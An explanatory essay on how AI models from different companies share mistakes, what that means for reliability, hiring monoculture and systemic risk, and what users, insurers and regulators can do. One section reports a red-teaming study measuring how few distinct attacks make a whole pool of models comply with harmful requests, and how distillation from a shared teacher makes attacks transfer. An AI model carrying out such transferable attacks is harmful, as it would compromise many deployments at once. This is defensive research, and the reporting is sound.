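Language models have also made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the idea again. If one model misunderstands the task and writes all the versions, the same error may appear in each of them even when the code looks different, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. Knight and Leveson made a similar criticism of earlier experiments, in which researchers had assumed that two programs were correct whenever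 they agreed.

The comparison with software overstates the danger in one respect. Knight and Leveson gave every program the same input, whereas a hospital and a bank that use the same model send it different requests, so most of its mistakes will affect them at different times. The mistakes will coincide if many users ask about the same thing at once, such as a newly recalled drug, or if an attacker uses the same trick on all of them.

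## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance, though a second model still catches many of the first one's errors. Researchers have measured the overlap on exam questions, forecasts, legal problems and job applications. Their results matter to any hospital or bank that hopes to protect itself by using two providers.

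### When two models are wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. On Stanford University's Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models matched 60 per cent of the time on average. Had they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time on average, against 13 per cent by chance.

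Even unconnected models could agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of the people who get a question wrong, and the other two attract 15 per cent each. Two students who answered independently and both got it wrong would then match about 54 per cent of the time. Tempting options could therefore explain much of the 60 per cent, without any connection between the models. Whatever the cause, a matching wrong answer looks like confirmation to a user who compares two models' answers.

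When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. Coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A Google model and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed.

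Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. To show this, they had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure removes this chance agreement:

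κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were actually both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

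Both studies tested models that are now old, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Work published in 2026 covers newer models and more kinds of tasks.

### How many independent opinions do several models provide?

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. The effective number of independent judges is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent.

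Three other studies found even less independence. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to sort software packages by whether they matter for cryptography. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

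| Task | Answers combined | Correlation (ρ) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging language | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Sorting software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Two of these correlations probably overstate how far the models share faults. The correlation for software packages is between the models' outputs rather than their errors, so some of it may come from agreement on the right answer. The correlation for forecasts partly reflects the unpredictability of the events. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they would face the same outcomes, even if neither was biased.

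The models' forecasting errors cannot all be due to unpredictable events, since people did much better on the same questions. The average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus community and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the three models. Spiro also cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between individual human forecasters' errors.

Different models' mistakes overlap less than the mistakes one model makes when asked the same question repeatedly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models with similar accuracy. When three answers were put to a vote, using different models raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The gain on a mathematics test was smaller and could have been due to chance.

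A model can also repeat the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which 53 participants put difficult questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. In a smaller check, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

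### How many errors does a second model catch?

Suppose a bank has two models check every fraud alert and sends an alert to a member of staff when they disagree. An error gets through only if both models make it. Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. It follows from the definition of correlation that both are wrong with probability

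p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the joint error rate if the models fail independently, and the second is what correlation adds. If one model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
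| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The better model makes 500 errors in 10,000 alerts. A second model with independent errors would expose 450 of them, but at a correlation of 0.26 it exposes only about 280. That is still a large benefit, but the bank's staff have to review about 1,060 alerts on which the models disagree, and the better model is right in most of those cases.

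Correlation matters even more when errors are rarer, as it did for the thousand firms. If two models are each wrong once in 100 cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong together about 27 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to test whether choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduces shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of truth or falsehood in each model's internal activity.

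With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Joint errors barely changed because correlation accounted for only about half of them. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, and the pairs from different families included some less accurate models. Even after allowing for this, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families cut joint errors by one percentage point at most. Joint error rates for individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so testing a particular pair seems better than relying on who developed the models.

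A more accurate second model can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the main model's. Suppose the bank's main model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the second model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong in 2.9 per cent of cases. If the second model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.26, both are wrong in 3.3 per cent of cases.

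Checking can be less reliable when one AI model grades another. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41 per cent.

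*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose models that differ more. The researchers collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Two answers that compress well together have a similar structure, and the researchers expected models that write similarly to make similar mistakes. On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, although the link was modest. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

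### What if every model is wrong?

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal the right one if no model gives it. The all-fail rate, β, is the share of cases in which every model in a pool is wrong. A system that always returns an answer from one of these models cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β, however it chooses among them.

Chen shows that the correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out β. For example, suppose three models answer 100 questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10. The correlation between any two models is then 0.375, but their errors could fall in either of these patterns:

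| Number of questions | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |

The all-fail rate is 10 per cent in pattern A and zero in pattern B. However, a low β does not guarantee that voting will work. In pattern B, if the two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong on 30 questions, which is worse than any one model alone.

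Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, so β, the share of problems that every model failed, was 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent, or about seven problems. A more detailed version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The standard prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as more were added, as one would expect if every model fails on the same few problems.

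With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The gap between 17 and seven would also disappear if, for ten of the 330 problems, the answer key was wrong or the grading program rejected correct answers. There is some reason to suspect this, because the best model scored only 83.6 per cent, whereas leading models had scored well above 90 per cent on MATH-500 in 2025. Chen acknowledges that the grading is sensitive to how a program extracts each answer, and regraded everything after finding that an earlier method marked long answers wrongly.

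Results on other tests varied widely:

| Test | Questions every model missed | β |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics problems | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| GPQA, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The difference between the two GPQA results comes partly from guessing. In the multiple-choice test, 52 models chose from four options per question. If all 52 had guessed at random, the chance that every model would get a given question wrong would have been about one in three million. When many models take a multiple-choice test, the share of questions that every model gets wrong can therefore be almost zero even if none of them knows the answers.

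The 12.7 per cent may be too high, because some questions are hard to interpret without their answer options. A panel of five AI models also graded the written answers, and those models could have shared errors. Still, hospitals and law firms mostly ask for written work, so the multiple-choice result is probably less relevant.

### Why do models share mistakes?

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause, but companies seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to check. Spiro found indirect evidence for it in the forecasts. The models overestimated the likelihood of events most in subjects such as technology, where human forecasters had also overestimated it most before ChatGPT's release. The correlation across subjects was 0.87, which is consistent with the models having learned people's biases from their writing. But there were only five subjects, so the correlation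 could be a coincidence.

Similar training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models with this extra training. A few models with an unusual network design did not seem to break the pattern.

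Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, can pass mistakes from one company's model to another's. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A customer who bought both versions would have two models with different names that were both trained on R1's outputs.

Hard questions can also make models fail together even without these connections, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

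A wrong answer key can make models appear to share a mistake, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5 per cent of its questions as possibly having wrong answers, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' answers on simple, carefully checked statements, slightly higher than the 0.24 on their least reliable set of questions. Faulty answer keys therefore seem unlikely to be the main cause of correlated errors, although they could account for much of a small β.

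Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to shared mistakes. A convincing experiment would compare models that were identical except for one feature, such as their training data. Training large models for this purpose would be expensive.

### Do test questions represent real work?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that law students and a legal team wrote and experts checked. The study comes closer to professional work than most benchmarks do. Its subject has practical importance because about a third of the 3,152 Colombian judicial employees in an official survey had used AI systems.

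On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine, so a lawyer might not count these three as the models' mistakes. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid.

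The models also had to answer from memory, without internet access. A law firm's product would normally look up the relevant statute, which should correct some shared errors caused by old or missing training data. But if every product searches the same incomplete database, they could share new errors. Routine work is also usually easier than a benchmark, so both models should be wrong less often, but we can't infer from this how correlated their remaining errors will be. Tieman and Markou did not study models that use tools and carry out longer tasks, leaving them for future work.

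In another test on realistic material, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75<sup>20</sup>). When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the set, about 20 per cent got none.

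Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models' agreement was correct. All the firms in the simulation were also filling the same job. But the result illustrates how little it might protect applicants if firms use different models.

An organisation that wants to measure shared errors in its own work usually has no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one, even if nobody has checked which it is. On the four datasets where they used this test, it found between 30 and 78 per cent of the models' shared errors, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes. It misses cases in which both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, which may be the most dangerous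 because the models look consistent.

### Do shared errors reach people's decisions?

Shared model errors do the most harm when people act on them, but there is little direct evidence of how often people do. Spiro looked for signs of reliance on AI in forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If people had begun to rely on AI, their forecasts should have moved towards the models'.

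They did move slightly in that direction, but they also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasts usually do when more information comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a busy loan officer with an AI recommendation on the screen may behave very differently. The site takes the median of its users' forecasts, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot. Forecasters in early 2023 could not have consulted Spiro's three models, which came out later.

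### Can one attack work on models from several companies?

An attack transfers if it works on one model and also works on another. A hospital that uses two AI providers is better protected against an attacker only if the attack does not transfer between their models.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models' weaknesses overlap by estimating how many distinct attacks it would take to make every model in a pool comply with a harmful request. For a pool of eight models, the number would be one if they all had the same weakness and could be as high as eight if they had no weaknesses in common.

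They then trained the models further on the outputs of a shared teacher, first DeepSeek-R1 and afterwards Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated the measurement:

| Pool | Attacks needed at first | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five providers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Both pools became easier to compromise as a group. In a third pool, of ten small models, the researchers also tracked each model's individual resistance to attacks. This fell by about 5 per cent, while the difficulty of compromising most of the pool fell by 15 per cent. A company that tested each model separately could therefore miss much of the change.

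It is less clear that the shared teacher was the cause. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared each pool with the same pool before the extra training, and further training can weaken a model's safeguards whichever model is the teacher. Giving each model in a comparison pool a different teacher would help separate the two explanations. The larger fall in the group measure suggests that general weakening was not the only cause, but the two measures use different scales.

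The experiments also assumed an attacker with full access to the models' files. Anyone can get these files for open-weight models, but outsiders can't get them for Claude or ChatGPT, so they might find those models harder to attack. But the search may have missed more efficient attacks, so the true numbers could be lower than those in the table.

Filtering the teacher's outputs for harmful text may not stop a weakness from passing to the new model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research in which distillation passed on traits that were not visible in the training data.

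## Can a shared model be safer than many different ones?

A shared model can be safer than many different ones if it fails less often. How much less often depends on how the damage adds up. Any improvement in reliability is enough if each failure does the same harm regardless of what else fails. But if simultaneous failures make one another worse, the shared model may have to be several times as reliable as the separate ones, or even ninety times as reliable.

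### What sharing can improve

The alternatives to a good shared model may be worse. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial AI services that classified text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. Three services labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with error rates of 4.3, 11.1 and 48.6 per cent. If a third of users had chosen each service, the average error rate would have been 21.3 per cent, about five times that of the best one. The gap between these services was unusually wide. On most of the 11 datasets, the services' accuracies were within 5 to 10 percentage points of one another.

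All three services were wrong on the same 2.1 per cent of the reviews. Using all three could therefore have halved the best service's errors, but only if the user could tell which answer was right when the services disagreed.

Sharing also concentrates money and expertise. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that in 2001 Lui Sha considered whether a software team with a limited budget should write one reliable program or three that vote, and almost always favoured the single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, note that diverse software was more reliable "on average" than a single version in experiments. Both findings could be right, because a version that gets the whole budget should be better than one that gets a third of it.

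Repairing a shared model also protects more people. Suppose a hidden flaw gives each hospital a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake every month, and the first mistake leads the provider to correct the model. If 1,000 hospitals share the model, the first mistake comes after about three days on average, and the correction protects them all. If they instead use 100 different models, each used by ten hospitals and each with its own flaw, a flaw lasts about ten months on average, and the hospitals suffer 100 mistakes in total instead of one.

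In practice, people may trace only one mistake in 50 back to the model. The average total is then 5,000 mistakes with different models and 50 with a shared one, so sharing keeps its advantage. Sharing would lose that advantage if the flaw first appeared as a failure at all 1,000 hospitals on the same day.

Competition between separate models may not help the users whom every model fails. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the services they studied improved, cases that all its rivals had got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10 per cent of those it did correct.

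Regulators also benefit from having fewer systems to examine. A regulator with the staff to test five models a year could test each of five leading models every year, but would need 20 years to test 100 models once.

### How much more reliable must the shared model be?

Suppose 1,000 firms can either use different models or share one. If they use different models, each firm has a 1 per cent probability, p, of a serious failure in any year. If they share one, all the firms fail together with probability q, and otherwise none fails.

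If total damage is proportional to the number of failures, sharing is better whenever q is below p. A shared model that failed in 0.9 per cent of years would meet this condition.

Now suppose damage grows with the square of the number of failures. With the shared model, the average damage is 1,000²q. With different models, it is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. Setting the two equal and dividing by 1,000² gives the break-even failure rate:

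q = p² + p(1 − p)/n

Here n is the effective number of firms, which depends on how correlated their failures are when they use different models:

| Correlation with different models (ρ) | Break-even, proportional damage | Break-even, squared damage | Improvement needed for squared damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.011% | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.26% | 4 times |
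| 0.5 | 1% | 0.51% | 2 times |

When failures are rare and the correlation between different models' failures (ρ) is not close to zero, a shared model has to be roughly 1/ρ times as reliable as those models to be equally safe. Sharing is therefore easier to justify when the alternatives are less independent. In tests, models from different companies often have error correlations above 0.25, which would put the required improvement below a factor of four. But those tests compared answers to the same questions. Rival providers' outages seem to coincide much less often, so the required improvement is probably larger for outages.

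For ordinary mistakes, the table overstates how reliable a shared model must be, because the model's users send different requests and do not all get a wrong answer at once. If sharing raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 instead of to 1, the break-even rate is 0.54 per cent, so the shared model needs to be only about twice as reliable.

Concentrating the testing budget might achieve improvements of this size. Suppose one model receives all the testing money that ten providers would have spent separately. If its failure rate is inversely proportional to spending, it falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, slightly below the break-even rate of 0.11 per cent for a correlation of 0.1. If the rate falls only with the square root of spending, it drops to 0.32 per cent, which is too high. Nobody seems to have measured which relationship is closer to the truth for AI models.

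### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

A small example shows how Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about shared algorithms can arise. Two firms each want to hire one person from a pool of one outstanding candidate and several ordinary ones, and chance decides which firm chooses first.

Suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm can hold its own interviews, which miss her 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's interviews. Or it can buy a ranking from an algorithm that misses her only 15 per cent of the time but gives both firms the same list.

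If both firms interview, they both miss her 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so one of them hires her 91 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they both miss her 15 per cent of the time, so one of them hires her 85 per cent of the time. In both cases, each firm has half that chance of hiring her.

If only one firm uses the algorithm, it hires her 85 per cent of the time when it chooses first. When it chooses second, it can hire her only if the other firm has missed her, which brings its chance down to 25.5 per cent (0.3 × 0.85). Its average is about 55.3 per cent. The same reasoning fills in the rest of the table, which gives a firm's chance of hiring her:

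| | Rival interviews | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm interviews | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring the candidate instead of 45.5. Although the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's interviews, sharing it gives the two firms one chance to notice her instead of two.

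This happens only if the algorithm is moderately better than the interviews. If it missed her less than 9 per cent of the time, sharing it would be better than two separate sets of interviews. A firm whose rival used it would prefer to interview if it missed her more than about 18 per cent of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof covers more general rankings, but the losses in their examples are small. In one, the firms' hires were worth about 4 per cent less than if both had used human judgement. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a standard model of ranking in which sharing makes no difference.

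*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that if firms choose their sources of advice freely, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of choices. This limit on the loss holds for any number of firms, provided the rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A badly biased ranking can cause a larger loss. Losing half would still be serious, so the small losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are more reassuring than the limit.

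### Hiring with many firms

Independent judgement becomes much more valuable when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models firms that all want the best applicants but can only estimate each applicant's quality. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant who scores above its bar, and applicants accept the offer they like most.

When each firm has its own scores, an applicant needs only one high score to get a job. Suppose applicants' true values run from 0 to 1, and each score can be too high or too low by up to 0.5, with every error in that range equally likely. The error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.29. With 25 firms, an applicant's highest score is too high by about 0.46 on average, but this error is nearly the same for everyone, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Ranking applicants by their highest score therefore comes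 close to ranking them by their true value.

In Peng and Garg's simulation of 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 jobs, almost all the jobs went to the better applicants when each firm scored applicants separately. When the firms shared one score, some weak applicants got jobs and some strong ones did not, and adding more firms would not have helped.

The shared score was better for applicants in one respect. Anyone who qualified at one firm qualified at all of them, so nearly everyone who got a job got it at their favourite firm. Separate scores more often left people with a lower choice. They also improved the chances of people who sent more applications, which favours those who can afford to. In American college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through a common online form were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

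### Does sharing shut more people out?

Critics of shared algorithms worry most about systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person. Toups and colleagues give the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two cannot get a job at any of the companies. If each company rejects a different two, everyone still has a chance at the other companies, although each company's error rate is 20 per cent in both cases.

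Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this objection fails when the number of jobs is fixed. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing changes which ten. A candidate ranked second on a shared list still gets a job, because the next firm will hire them once the top candidate has gone.

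Sharing one algorithm could still be worse for a particular group, such as people of one race, but Hedden and Raghavan show that this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would certainly shut that group out, while a mixture might not. If none did, sharing one would guarantee that no group was shut out, but a mixture could still leave a whole group without jobs by chance.

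Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, who developed the exclusion objection with several colleagues, cares about more than the final number of jobs. The announcement of her talk at MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) contrasts people's mistakes, which usually vary, with those of a shared model, which may wrongly reject the same person repeatedly. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, applicants have a real chance only if a human considers them, and anyone screened out by every algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They also doubt that human consideration is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

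Hedden and Raghavan seem right about the number of jobs, but their answer is less comforting to a good candidate whom every firm rejects because of the same mistake. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024), by Jain, Creel and Wilson, suggests adding some randomness to such decisions, and finds that this often reduces accuracy only slightly. Randomness would give people near the cutoff different results at different firms, even if the firms shared a model.

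### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often shared algorithms reject the same people. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games run by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models then recommended for or against them. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent.

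The vendor's models differed considerably. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for every job, and in a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

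These results don't show that the models shared mistakes. Some applicants may have been less suitable for most of the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what we would expect if the firms had decided independently. But those researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could lead even independent employers to reject the same people. We therefore can't determine from this comparison how much of the extra rejection came from sharing a vendor.

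The records are also relevant to Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that discrimination is easier to detect and remove in a single system. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6 per cent of positions. One vendor's records made this analysis possible, but anyone who looked only at the pooled figures would have missed the problem.

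### Putting the diversity inside one system

Hedden and Raghavan take the information argument for diversity more seriously than the exclusion argument. Separate algorithms can detect different strengths in candidates, which brings more information to the market than one algorithm of similar quality would. The benefit shrinks if the algorithms have similar training data and make similar mistakes. It can also disappear if very large errors are common, because the highest score then mostly identifies the candidate whose score was most inflated by error.

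One proposal is to combine many algorithms into a single one, called an ensemble, that every firm uses. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble gave each candidate the average of the scores that separate firms would have given. The ensemble was best at choosing candidates, separate algorithms were slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the information, whereas a firm with its own algorithm used only its own part.

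Diversity also helps people find good options they would otherwise miss. If every firm always hires whoever looks best on past results, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to using a single algorithm. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms discovered more good candidates than an ordinary shared one did. The ensemble discovered about as many as the separate algorithms, and its hires performed better overall. Platforms such as LinkedIn also reduce the problem by deliberately trying options that don't look best.

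An ensemble can be hard to build in practice. To combine the judgements of every firm's hiring managers, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Combining several foundation models is easier, because a program can send the same question to each. But it costs more than using one model, and correlated errors limit the gain.

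### How much of this applies outside hiring?

The argument about fixed places does not apply to most other uses of AI. When a firm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job, but a hospital that gives one patient the wrong dose does not improve any other patient's treatment. Hedden and Raghavan think their argument also fits lending and college admissions, where money or places are limited, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

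Using different models can reduce the number of patients who go untreated when a second doctor can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two doctors use different models that each miss a disease in 5 per cent of the patients who have it, and the errors have a correlation of 0.26. Both models miss it in about 15 of every 1,000 such patients. If the doctors instead share one model with the same error rate, and it gives both the same answer, they miss it in 50. But a shared model with a 1 per cent error rate would miss only ten, fewer than the two different models, so the choice also depends on how accurate each model is.

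The hiring models also assume that the algorithms keep working. In an outage, the number of jobs that firms fill is no longer fixed. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 60 of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, in 2023. They warn that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

An attack on a shared model can also do more damage in banking than in hiring. A criminal who learns how to fool a shared fraud detector can steal from every bank that uses it, while an applicant who learns how to fool a shared hiring algorithm can still take only one job. The models of hiring leave out this difference, along with the better defences that a large provider can afford.

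The hiring models also leave out harm that builds up across sectors. They add up the value of the people each firm hires, so one firm's bad choice does not make another's more harmful. If a shared model fails at a hospital and an ambulance service at the same time, each failure can make the other worse, which is closer to the case where damage grows with the square.

Organisations that share a foundation model do not always get the same results from it. *Picking on the Same Person* found that the way developers adapted a foundation model significantly affected how uniform the outcomes were. Different adaptations could therefore provide some diversity in ordinary decisions, but none would work during an outage of the underlying model. An ensemble of five models has the same weakness if one company runs it. It may be as accurate as five separate services, but users lose all five models if the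 company's servers fail.

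## What can users, insurers and regulators do?

Users can prepare for outages and withdrawals fairly cheaply, but shared errors are harder to guard against because a backup model may make the same mistake. Insurers can cover an AI failure at one company more easily than a failure that hits thousands of clients at once. Existing laws deal with very capable models and with technology companies that banks depend on, but they do not measure how many hospitals, banks and other services would stop working if one model failed.

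### Which remedy suits which failure?

An organisation first has to find out what it depends on. A report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen recommends tracing AI dependencies beyond direct suppliers (described in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). For example, a hospital could ask the vendor of its note-taking software which model the product uses and which cloud company runs it.

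| Failure | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A tested second provider with spare capacity, or manual work | A second account with the same provider |
| Shared error | Checks against independent records, and pooled error reports | A second model with similar training data |
| Attack | Limits on what the model can do without approval | A second model with the same weakness |
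| Bad update | Fixed model versions and staged releases | A backup that nobody uses until someone notices the fault |
| Withdrawal | A local copy, or a provider under another government | A second provider under the same order |

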